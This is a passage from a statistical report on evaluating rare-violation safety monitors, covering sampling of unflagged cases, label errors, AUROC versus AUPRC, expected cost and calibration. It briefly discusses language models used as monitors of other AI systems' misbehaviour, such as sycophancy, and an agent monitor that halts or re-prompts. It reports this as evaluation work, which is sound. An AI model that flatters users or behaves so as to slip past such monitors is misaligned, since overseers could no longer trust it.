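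For F-beta, the evaluator can bootstrap whole runs, drawing runs at random and keeping all the windows in each. With many windows per run, Anglin found it more reliable to redraw the windows within each run as well. Neither method helps much when there are very few runs. U-Balance's 22 unsafe windows may come from only a handful of occasions when the robot got stuck, and no formula can make up for occasions missing from the recording.

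### What new random seeds measure

Developers often train a model several times with different random seeds and report the average score and its spread. The seed changes the model's starting values and the order of the training data. Sharifi and colleagues trained each of their taxiing forecasters 30 times. The spread shows how much the score depends on randomness in training, which is useful to know before retraining a model. But it doesn't show how much the score depends on which violations are in the test, because all 30 versions are tested on the same ones.

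Suppose a test has 20 violations, two of them very hard to predict, and all 30 versions of a model miss those two and catch the other 18. Recall is 0.90 for every version, so the spread between versions is zero. The confidence interval for recall is still 0.70 to 0.97, because another test might contain no hard violations, or five. Treating the 30 results as 600 separate violations would shrink the interval to about 0.87 to 0.92, even though the test has only 20 violations.

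Cross-validation has the advantage of using every violation for testing, but the problems with averaging across folds remain. To account for chance in both the choice of runs and the training, an evaluator can resample the runs and pick one of the trained versions at random on each repeat.

### How many cases someone has to label

The usual way to narrow the interval is to find more violations, which is slow when they are rare. At 0.1% prevalence, finding about 100 violations requires labelling 100,000 random cases, which takes over 800 hours at 30 seconds each.

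Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, express the burden as a formula. To estimate recall R with a standard error of w from random cases, the evaluator must label about

N = R(1 − R) / (w² × π)

of them, where π is the prevalence. For a recall of 0.90 and a standard error of 0.03, N is 1,000 at 10% prevalence and 100,000 at 0.1%. The corresponding formula for accuracy doesn't include π, so a test can be large enough to measure accuracy precisely and still be far too small for recall.

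The table gives the interval around a measured recall of 0.90 for tests of different sizes.

| Violations in the test | 95% interval for recall | Random cases to label at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70–0.97 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 0.79–0.96 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 0.83–0.94 | 100,000 |
| 200 | 0.85–0.93 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.88–0.92 | 1,000,000 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many violations, so the last few digits of a score require the most data. Bai and colleagues report that their lunar lander model identified 99.18% of positive cases, but they give no interval. Estimating that figure to within 0.01 percentage points would take about three million crashes.

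### When people check only the warnings

In everyday operation, staff usually check only the warnings. This is enough to measure precision but not recall, because every missed violation is among the cases that triggered no warning.

Suppose a predictor scores 1,000,000 windows and issues 2,000 warnings, of which 800 are correct. Its precision is 0.40. Its recall is 800 / (800 + misses), and the misses could be anywhere among the 998,000 windows without a warning. Suppose staff check 1,000 of these unwarned windows at random and find no violations. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unwarned windows, or about 3,000, could still be misses. Recall may therefore be anywhere from about 21% (800 / 3,800) to 100%, and F3 from 0.22 to 0.87.

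*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) covers the same design for programs that search electronic health records (EHR) for a particular diagnosis or outcome. Reviewers read the records of every patient the program flagged and a random sample of the rest. When the sample contains no misses, Tang and colleagues calculate an exact limit on the number of misses, using a slightly stricter standard than the rule of three. In this case the limit would allow about 3,700 misses, so recall could be as low as 18%.

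Staff checked one in 998 silent windows, so if they find one violation among the 1,000 they checked, it represents an estimated 998 misses. With 800 violations caught, the estimated recall is then 44%. Without this weighting, an analyst would count only one miss and report a recall of 99.9%. Medical statisticians call this error partial verification bias. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes it as a missing-data problem, because the true outcome is unknown for everyone whom doctors did not examine further.

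The single violation moves the recall estimate from 100% to 44%, so 1,000 silent windows are too few. Showing that recall is at least 0.80 requires ruling out more than 200 misses among the 998,000 silent windows, which takes a sample of about 15,000 with no violations. Even a small sample is better than none, though, because it can expose a very bad predictor. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which audits labels that AI systems gave to job postings, likewise concludes that someone has to read the unflagged cases at least once. In its main example, the misses distorted the results more than the false positives did.

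Staff who check only warnings can still compare the recall of two predictors that ran on the same windows. The total number of violations is the same for both, so if one caught 800 and the other 600, the first one's recall is a third higher, even though neither recall is known.

### Sampling by risk score

Most silent windows are obviously safe, so a random sample wastes most of the labelling effort. An evaluator can instead sample risky-looking windows more often and correct for this by weighting each sampled window by one divided by its chance of selection. A window with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as 10 windows.

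Suppose the predictor in the last example missed 200 violations, so its true recall is 0.80, and 180 of those misses are among the 8,000 silent windows with the highest scores. A random sample of 1,000 silent windows has an 82% chance of containing no misses, which gives an estimated recall of 1, and a 16% chance of containing exactly one, which gives an estimate of 0.44.

With the same budget, the evaluator could label 800 of the 8,000 high-scoring windows and 200 of the other 990,000. The first group would yield about 18 misses, each counting as 10, and the second would almost certainly yield none. The estimated recall would be about 0.82, usually between 0.75 and 0.89.

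This estimate is much better, but it assumes that the low-scoring windows contain few violations, and 200 labels are too few to confirm that. By the rule of three, even if all 200 windows are safe, there could be nearly 15,000 misses among 990,000. If the predictor gives low scores to an entire type of violation, the sample would likely miss those violations too. For this reason, *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026), a paper on database searches that use AI models, always includes some uniform random sampling in its score-based selection.

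Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, worked out which selection probabilities give the most precise estimate of an F-score. In this report's notation, with p for a window's probability of a violation, F for the F-beta score and α = 1/(1 + β²), the chance of selecting a window should be proportional to

(1 − α) × F × √p for a silent window, and

√(p(1 − F)² + α²(1 − p)F²) for a window with a warning.

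A silent window's chance of being sampled is proportional to the square root of its risk, so a silent window with a hundredth of another's risk is still a tenth as likely to be sampled. If F3 is 0.70, a silent window with a 1% risk should be about a third as likely to enter the sample as a warning with a 40% chance of being right. The formula requires F, which the evaluator is trying to find, and accurate probabilities, which many models don't provide.

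*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) deals with both problems by labelling in rounds. After each round, the method uses the new labels to correct the model's probabilities and update the estimate of F1, then selects the next batch. In tests on image classifiers for categories that make up at most 0.1% of the images, it needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. With 100 labels, its estimate of F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.07. A random sample of 50,000 labelled images gave an only slightly more precise estimate, with a standard deviation of about 0.055.

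Part of the saving comes from a shortcut that would be risky for a safety monitor. The method samples only from the highest-scoring images and widens the range with each round. Poms and colleagues accept that this may leave out some misses because, in their tests, the gain in the estimate's precision outweighs the slight bias. But if a safety monitor has a blind spot, the misses the method leaves out are the ones the operator most needs to know about.

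The saving also depends on how well the scores indicate where the errors are. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) estimates the overall error rates of six classifiers, a simpler task than estimating F-beta. On a set of handwritten digits with an error rate of 1%, score-based sampling with 100 labels was about eight times as efficient as random sampling, meaning its mean squared error was about an eighth as large. On a small breast cancer dataset, it was slightly less efficient than random sampling (0.92 times). Dividing the cases into groups first and sampling by score within each group raised the relative efficiency to 1.65.

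An evaluator can also test the scores before relying on them. Tang and colleagues start with a random pilot sample and switch to risk-based sampling only if the pilot suggests it will help. In their simulations, it reduced the error when misses clustered in certain risk groups and made little difference otherwise.

### Errors in the labels

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. At low prevalence, even a small rate of labelling errors can produce more false violations than real ones. In 100,000 windows with a prevalence of 0.1%, there are 100 violations and 99,900 safe windows. If the labellers mistakenly mark 0.5% of the safe windows as violations, they add about 500 false violations, five for each real one.

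The effect on the scores depends on where the errors occur. The predictor from the second section, with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02, issues 2,088 warnings on these windows, and 90 of those warnings are correct.

| | Correct labels | Errors unrelated to warnings | All errors on windows with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled violations | 100 | 600 | 600 |
| Measured recall | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
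| Measured precision | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.28 |
| Measured F3 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.79 |

If the labelling errors are independent of the warnings, the predictor gives no warning for 98% of the windows wrongly labelled as violations, and each of these counts as a miss. Measured recall falls sharply while precision hardly changes. If the labellers make their mistakes on the same windows that the predictor gets wrong, both measures rise and the predictor looks far better than it is. This could happen when labellers can see the warnings, or when a language model does the labelling and relies on the same misleading cues as the predictor.

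Errors in the other direction distort the scores much less. If labellers overlook 5% of the real violations at random, the test loses five of its 100 violations, recall stays at about 0.90, and precision falls from 0.043 to 0.041.

The easiest safeguard is to have a second labeller check every case labelled as a violation, without seeing the predictor's warnings. Here that means checking 600 windows instead of relabelling all 100,000. The check is especially important for silent windows that carry a large weight. In the case with 1,000,000 windows, the same 0.5% error rate would produce about five false misses in the sample of 1,000 silent windows. Each would count as 998 misses, adding nearly 5,000 that never happened and lowering the estimated recall to 0.14.

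A statistical correction for labelling errors is less dependable, because a small mistake in the assumed error rate can greatly change the result. If 0.6% of windows carry a violation label and the labellers wrongly mark 0.5% of safe windows, the true prevalence is about 0.1%. But if the error rate is 0.4%, the prevalence is about 0.2%, and if it is 0.6%, there may be no violations. The same problem arises in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026), which estimates how often users of an online platform see content that breaks its rules. A language model labels a daily sample that favours risky and widely seen content, and the system checks its labels against reference answers. The paper also analyses how labelling errors affect the estimate. The reference set has to be large, because distinguishing an error rate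 of 0.5% from one of 0.4% takes tens of thousands of safe cases with known labels.

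## Which measures should be reported beside F-beta, or in its place?

F-beta scores a predictor at one threshold, with the weight on misses set by beta. It can't show whether the predictor ranks cases well at other thresholds, whether a monitor is worth having, or whether violations forecast at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Other measures can be used to assess these things, though several of them also change with prevalence.

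### Ranking cases without a threshold

To judge a predictor before choosing a threshold, developers try every threshold and plot the results. The table shows these results for the 1,000 windows in the third section, 50 of which lead to a violation.

| Warn at or above | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.013 (every window) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1 |
| False positive rate | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.20 | 1 |
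| Precision | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate. The area under it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen safe window, with ties counting as half. It is 0.84 here, compared with 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Developers usually estimate the area under it, AUPRC, by average precision, which multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that threshold and adds up the results:

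0.16 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.24 × 0.17 + 0.20 × 0.05 ≈ 0.37.

Random scores would give an area equal to the prevalence, which is 0.05 here.

If the test had ten times as many safe windows of the same kind, AUROC would still be 0.84, but average precision would fall from 0.37 to 0.09. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, therefore warns against comparing average precision between datasets with different prevalences. It adds that rarity doesn't lower the maximum score, because a perfect ranking has an average precision of 1 at any prevalence.

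### Which area suits rare violations?

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues that a ROC curve can mislead because readers misjudge what its false positive rate means in practice. In the paper's example, a classifier has a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 on two datasets, so its point on the ROC plot is the same for both. Its precision, however, is 0.6 on the dataset with 10 positives and 10 negatives and only 0.33 on the one with 5 positives and 15 negatives.

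Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, also prefer precision-recall curves when one class is much rarer than the other. But they proved that if one predictor's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere on the ROC plot, the same is true on the precision-recall plot, and vice versa. This is because, at any given recall, the predictor with the lower false positive rate also has the higher precision. The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can therefore rank two predictors differently only if the predictors' curves cross.

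*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two measures weight false alarms differently. Both can be calculated from the false positive rates found by setting the threshold at each violation's score in turn. AUROC is one minus the average of these rates. AUPRC first divides each rate by the share of all cases that would draw a warning at that threshold, then averages the results, multiplies by the share of safe cases and subtracts from one. Because the share of cases drawing a warning is smallest near the top of the ranking, AUPRC gives the most weight to false alarms there.

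Suppose a predictor ranks 100 windows by risk, and the only two violations are in places 2 and 50. AUROC is 0.75 and average precision is 0.27. Swapping either violation with the safe window just above it raises AUROC by 0.005. But moving the first violation from place 2 to place 1 raises average precision to 0.52, whereas moving the second from place 50 to place 49 leaves it at 0.27.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on how people will use the predictor, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUROC when no particular use is planned, or when misses are very serious. An operator worried about misses will set a low threshold, so mistakes at the top of the ranking won't affect which violations go unnoticed. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are the more serious errors, for instance when a laboratory can test only a few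 candidate drugs.

Their mathematics is convincing, but the advice for cases where misses are much worse than false alarms is less convincing when violations are very rare. Suppose the prevalence is 0.1% and a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. The operator should then warn whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 1%. If the probabilities are correct, they average 0.1%, so at most a tenth of the windows can reach 1%. The threshold is therefore near the top of the ranking, even though a miss is so much worse than a false alarm. AUROC weights all false positive rates from 0 to 1 equally, and 99% of that range is above 0.01, where precision can't exceed about 0.09 at this prevalence. One predictor could have a much higher AUROC than another because of differences at thresholds that no operator would choose.

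AUPRC gives most weight to the top of the ranking, regardless of where the operator will set the threshold. If a developer knows roughly how many false alarms staff can handle, recall at that false positive rate is more informative than AUPRC or the area under the ROC curve. Some researchers instead calculate the area under only part of the ROC curve. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object that there is no principled way to choose which part, because the lowest acceptable recall depends on the prevalence and the false positive rate.

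Another disadvantage of AUPRC is that it can favor settings where violations are more common when one monitor covers several settings. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups of cases, with positives making up 5% of one and 1% of the other, and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the group with more positives and made it worse in the other. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the bias grew with the difference in prevalence. A developer who tunes a taxiing monitor by average precision could similarly end up with one that works best at the airports where violations are most common.

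McDermott and colleagues also searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and 144 cited Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the precision-recall curve but never say that the area under it is the better score.

Van Calster and colleagues agree with McDermott and colleagues. They see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, and object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation. *VAE-Inf* (2026) still says that AUROC can mislead because common cases may dominate it. The heart study reports AUROC too, but chooses its model by average precision because a screening tool works at the top of the ranked list. That is a better reason to use average precision than rarity alone. Reporting both areas along with the prevalence takes no extra effort.

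### Powers's case against F-beta

Powers has other objections to F-beta besides its dependence on prevalence, which the second section discussed. In an earlier paper, Powers objected that F-beta does not account for how well a system handles negative cases or for successes due to chance. Powers later listed seven flaws, one of which is that 1 − F1 is not a true mathematical distance. That matters for grouping similar items but hardly for scoring warnings.

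F-beta leaves out true negatives, and the usual defence is that they are plentiful and uninformative. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F∗: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, consider it reasonable to ignore them in fraud detection, where there may be a huge number of unflagged legitimate transactions, but not in medical diagnosis, where it can matter that healthy people are correctly diagnosed. Taxiing is closer to fraud detection. An aircraft that sits safely at the gate for another hour adds 3,600 true negatives to a log with one window per second, but we learn nothing about the monitor from them. Powers accepts that F-beta is "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class.

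Guessing inflates F1 less as violations become rarer. A predictor that always warns gets a high F1 only when violations are common, so a high F1 at low prevalence can't come from guessing. Powers is right that chance matters on balanced benchmarks. Even when violations are rare, published results should include the number of true negatives, because readers need it to calculate the false positive rate.

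### Alternatives at one threshold

Powers's preferred measure, informedness, is recall minus the false positive rate. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary statistical correlation between warnings and violations:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect predictor and about 0 for random warnings. For the taxiing example in the first section, it is (40 × 890 − 60 × 10) / √(100 × 50 × 950 × 900) ≈ 0.54. Unlike F1, it stays the same if safe windows become the positive class.

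F∗, which Hand and colleagues propose as a more readable version of F1, is

F∗ = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = F1 / (2 − F1).

In the taxiing example, F∗ is 40 / 110, or 0.36, so the predictor was right in 36% of the windows that had a warning, a violation or both. F∗ is the same as Gilbert's ratio of verification from the second section. It is easier to explain than F1, but it ranks predictors in the same order, so if the predictor with the highest F1 is a bad choice, using F∗ instead won't help.

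Weather forecasters also have measures for very rare events. When an event becomes more extreme, they tend to catch a smaller share of cases and to forecast it less often, so recall and the false positive rate both shrink towards zero, and informedness shrinks with them. Christopher Ferro and David Stephenson proposed the extremal dependence index (EDI) in 2011 to deal with this:

EDI = (ln FPR − ln R) / (ln FPR + ln R).

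A forecaster with a recall of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 0.0001 has an EDI of 0.6. If both rates fall for a more extreme event, to 0.01 and 0.00000001, EDI is still 0.6, while informedness drops from 0.10 to 0.01. EDI's weakness is that it equals 1 whenever recall is 1, even if the forecaster raises false alarms on half of the safe days.

Here are the scores for the predictor from the second section, which has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02.

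| Prevalence | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| F∗ | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| MCC | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Informedness | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| EDI | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls as violations become rarer, much as F1 does. When nearly all negative predictions are correct, MCC is approximately the square root of precision times recall, so the true negatives in its formula make little difference. Van Calster and colleagues also find its value hard to interpret.

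Informedness has a more serious problem when used to choose a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues point out that maximising it amounts to warning whenever the probability of a violation exceeds the prevalence. This treats a miss as equal to 99 false alarms at 1% prevalence and 999 at 0.1%, regardless of how much harm each causes. F3 also gives a miss more weight relative to a false alarm as violations become rarer, but the increase is much smaller.

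A report can also give the rates of the two kinds of error separately. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of other AI systems and reported each model's miss rate (one minus recall) and false positive rate. The test contains 1,505 pairs, each with one example of misbehaviour and one harmless response to the same task. The monitors see finished responses, so they detect misbehaviour rather than predict it. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false positive rates, with a correlation of −0.54.

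In one of their experiments, a single score could have hidden a high false positive rate that is obvious when misses and false positives are reported separately. After the researchers trained a small model on examples of sycophancy, where an AI gives in to a user's suggestion or another misleading cue, it had few misses in almost every category but flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses. On a balanced test, a monitor with no misses and a false positive rate in that range would still have an F3 between 0.91 and 0.94.

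### Putting a price on the errors

Anyone who has to choose a monitor eventually has to compare misses with false alarms. Expected cost does this openly. If a miss is as bad as c false alarms, then

expected cost = (c × FN + FP) / N,

where N is the number of cases. Net benefit, the version most common in medical research, counts gains instead:

net benefit = TP / N − (1/c) × FP / N.

At the same c, net benefit and expected cost rank predictors on a given test in the same order, because net benefit equals the prevalence minus the ratio of expected cost to c. As the third section showed, c also sets the threshold, which is 10% when a miss is as bad as nine false alarms (c = 9).

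Suppose two predictors monitor 10,000 windows with 100 violations, and the operator decides that a miss is as bad as nine false alarms. The cost column is the number of false alarms plus nine times the number of misses.

| | Misses | False alarms | F3 | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor C | 30 | 30 | 0.70 | 300 | 0.0067 |
| Predictor D | 15 | 195 | 0.72 | 330 | 0.0063 |
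| Never warn | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Always warn | 0 | 9,900 | 0.09 | 9,900 | −0.10 |

D has the higher F3, but C suits the operator's trade-off better. D misses 15 fewer violations than C but raises 165 more false alarms, or 11 per miss avoided, which is more than the operator will accept. Starting from C's results, F3 rises as long as each miss avoided adds fewer than about 13 false alarms, not the nine that β = 3 might suggest.

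The difference grows as violations become rarer. With ten times as many safe windows and the same false positive rates, C would raise 300 false alarms and D 1,950. C's cost would be 570 and D's 2,085, compared with 900 for never warning. The operator would be better off switching D off, but D's F3 of 0.29 does not show this. A monitor that never warns has an F-beta of 0, so any monitor with at least one correct warning scores higher, however many false alarms it raises.

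Net benefit has a low maximum when violations are rare, because it can't exceed the prevalence. Some researchers divide it by the prevalence to get a score with a maximum of 1. In the table, this score would be 0.67 for C and 0.63 for D. Van Calster and colleagues note that decision scientists object to dividing by the prevalence, because a predictor's usefulness depends partly on it.

Net benefit depends on how many false alarms a miss is worth, which nobody knows exactly. F-beta also assumes a value for this, but most of its users never see it. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a decision curve, which plots net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, alongside the results of always and never intervening. For predictors C and D, the curve would show that C is better if a miss is worth fewer than 11 false alarms and D is better if it is worth more. An operator who can't say whether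 a miss is worth 5 or 8 false alarms can still choose C.

A more serious weakness for alarms is that these formulas give every false alarm the same weight. The two-hundredth in a week may do more harm than the first, because by then the crew has stopped paying attention to alarms. An operator should therefore look at false alarms per hour as well as the total cost.

### The medical guidance against F-scores

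Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures for models that support medical decisions. They checked whether each measure is "proper", meaning that a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score, and whether it either describes only statistical performance or correctly accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both conditions, fourteen met one, and only F1 met neither. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, keeps this conclusion. The guidance also lists similar problems with F-beta in general: it ignores true negatives and is hard to interpret.

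F1 isn't a proper measure, so a model can score higher by reporting wrong probabilities, as the example with 1,000 windows shows. Suppose again that a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, which puts the warning threshold at 0.048. With correct probabilities, the monitor warns in 230 windows and has an F1 of 0.29. A second model reports half the correct probability for every window, so windows with a true probability of 0.08 get 0.04 and fall below the threshold. The monitor then warns in only 80 windows, and its F1 rises to 0.43. But the total loss, measured in false alarms, also rises, from 390 to 492.

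Something similar happened in the guidance's case study. ADNEX is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons often use a threshold of 10% for more extensive surgery. At that threshold, it gave 414 true positives, 164 false positives and 20 misses among 894 women, for an F1 of 0.82. Its probabilities were too low on average, with 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, all the strictly proper measures improved, but F1 and most of the other summary scores at the 10% threshold became markedly worse. The higher probabilities put more women over the threshold, which raised recall but added false positives.

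At that threshold, ADNEX's net benefit before the correction was 0.443. Extensive surgery on every woman would have scored 0.428 by the same formula. The difference is equivalent to about 1.4 more correctly treated malignancies per 100 women, with no additional unnecessary operations. The gain is modest because nearly half of the women in the study had a malignant tumour and the threshold treated a missed malignancy as much worse than an unnecessary operation.

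Van Calster and colleagues conclude that every study should report AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. They also argue that researchers give too much attention to class imbalance. How rare an event is in a population doesn't determine how harmful an error would be, because that harm depends on the decision being made.

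The guidance doesn't cover tasks in which true negatives aren't well defined, such as finding lesions in a scan. Event-based scoring, from the sixth section, also lacks well-defined true negatives. AUROC can't be computed in these cases, but total cost can, since it needs only the misses and false alarms.

### Measuring what happens after the warning

A price for misses and false alarms is a stand-in for their consequences. Sometimes developers can measure the consequences directly.

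Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the error rates of a car's object recognition to calculate the probability that the car obeys every rule in a set. In their example, the car must stop before a pedestrian on the pavement, but must not stop there if no pedestrian is present or stop anywhere earlier on the road. Their model tracks the car's successive positions and speeds, and includes the wrong actions that wrong labels can cause. They conclude that tuning the recognition for recall isn't always the best way to meet such requirements, because a falsely detected pedestrian can make the car break a rule just as a missed one can.

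Wang, Wei and colleagues measured the consequences of using *ProbGuard*, the monitor from the first section that estimates an AI agent's probability of staying safe. They ran a simulated household agent, varying the minimum probability and how the monitor responds when its estimate falls below that minimum. The monitor either halts the agent or re-prompts it with a warning about the risk and lets it continue.

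| Response | Minimum probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Re-prompting cut unsafe runs by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Halting cut unsafe runs by 94% but kept only 18% of the completed tasks. Both used the same monitor and threshold, so F-beta on a set of recorded runs would be identical, and the difference comes entirely from the response to the monitor's alarms.

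These results also let an operator compare how many completed tasks are lost for each unsafe run prevented. Compared with no monitor, re-prompting loses about 0.4 completed tasks for each unsafe run it prevents. Switching from re-prompting to halting at 0.9 loses 3.3 tasks for each additional unsafe run prevented. That might be worthwhile if an unsafe run could start a fire, but not if it means a plate in the wrong cupboard. Halting at 0.5 is a poor choice however the operator weighs safety against completed tasks, because re-prompting gives both fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks.

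The driving tests in the same paper show another trade-off. In one collision scenario, raising the minimum from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the warning time from 12.6 to 38.7 seconds, but it also raised the false positive rate on safe drives from 0% to 100%. At 0.7 the monitor warned during every safe drive, so its warnings couldn't help a driver tell which drives were dangerous.

Measuring outcomes also avoids counting prevented violations as false alarms. Good scores after deployment can hide harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that medical models can rank patients well or give accurate probabilities and still make outcomes worse, because their predictions can be self-fulfilling. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast, those patients do badly and the forecast appears correct. An alarm that startles a pilot into swerving off the centreline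 would likewise count as a true positive.

### Are the probabilities right?

An operator can use a cost-based threshold only if the predictor's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that a forecast of 10% comes true about 10% of the time. A calibration plot checks this by grouping windows with similar forecasts and comparing the average forecast in each group with the share of those windows that led to a violation.

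The common method of dividing windows into ten equal groups works badly when violations are rare. At 0.1% prevalence, most groups will contain almost no violations, and the few windows near the threshold will share a group with thousands of safer ones. Narrower groups at the high end, or a smooth curve with a confidence band, work better. Van Calster and colleagues cite early guidelines that recommended at least 100 to 200 events.

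Calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful. A predictor that assigns every window a probability equal to the prevalence is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't separate dangerous windows from safe ones.

The Brier score measures calibration and separation together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe window. Lower is better. A program that always forecasts the prevalence has a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at 50% prevalence and about 0.001 at 0.1%. A developer who advertises a Brier score of 0.001 at 0.1% prevalence may have achieved nothing. (Van Calster and colleagues give 0.09 as the value at 1% prevalence, but that is the value at 10%. At 1% it is about 0.01.)

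The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the predictor with that program:

Brier skill = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π)).

The Brier skill score is 0 for always forecasting the prevalence and 1 for perfect forecasts. In the example with 1,000 windows, the Brier score is 0.0355. Always forecasting the prevalence of 5% would score 0.0475, so the skill score is 1 − 0.0355 / 0.0475, or about 0.25.

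The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that only the correct probabilities give the best expected score. But it hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a violation occurs after a forecast of 1%, the squared error is 0.98, and after a forecast of 0.01% it is 0.9998. Log loss, which is also strictly proper, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, or 4.6 in the first case and 9.2 in the second. Log loss is more useful if the operator's threshold is well below 1%, though one very confident miss can dominate the average.

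### Correcting probabilities after rebalanced training

Developers often train on data with extra violations, as the fifth section described. The model then learns probabilities that are right for the training data but too high for ordinary operation.

Suppose the developer of the 1,000-window predictor had repeated each violation 19 times in training, so that violations and safe windows were equally common. A well-trained model would then multiply the odds of a violation by 19. For a window with a true probability of 0.20, the odds would rise from 0.25 to 4.75, giving a predicted probability of 0.83. Even the safest windows, with a true probability of 0.013, would get a prediction of 0.20. Added up over all the windows, the predicted probabilities would imply about 318 violations instead of 50.

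The order of the windows would not change, so AUROC, average precision and the best achievable F-beta would stay the same. But the Brier score would rise from 0.0355 to 0.131 and the skill would fall from 0.25 to −1.75, far worse than always forecasting 5%. An operator using a threshold of 0.048 would get a warning in every window.

To undo the change, the developer rescales the odds, as in the fifth section, by multiplying them by

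(π / (1 − π)) / (π<sub>train</sub> / (1 − π<sub>train</sub>)),

where π<sub>train</sub> is the prevalence in the training data. Here that is (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.5 / 0.5), or 1/19.

This works if the developer only repeated violations or removed safe windows at random, but not if they generated synthetic violations or relabelled safe windows, as in U-Balance, because the model then learns a somewhat different definition of a violation. Models also rarely learn the training probabilities exactly.

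A safer method is to recalibrate the model on data with the ordinary mix of cases. Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX with logistic recalibration, which fits two numbers, a and b, in the equation

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds.

The number a moves all the forecasts up or down, and b makes them more or less extreme. If the only problem is that the developer repeated each violation 19 times, the fit should give b = 1 and a = −ln 19, or about −2.9, which is the same correction as before. As long as b is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of the cases, so it can't improve a bad ranking. It also requires violations that the developer hasn't used for training or for the final test, and there may be few of these when violations are rare.
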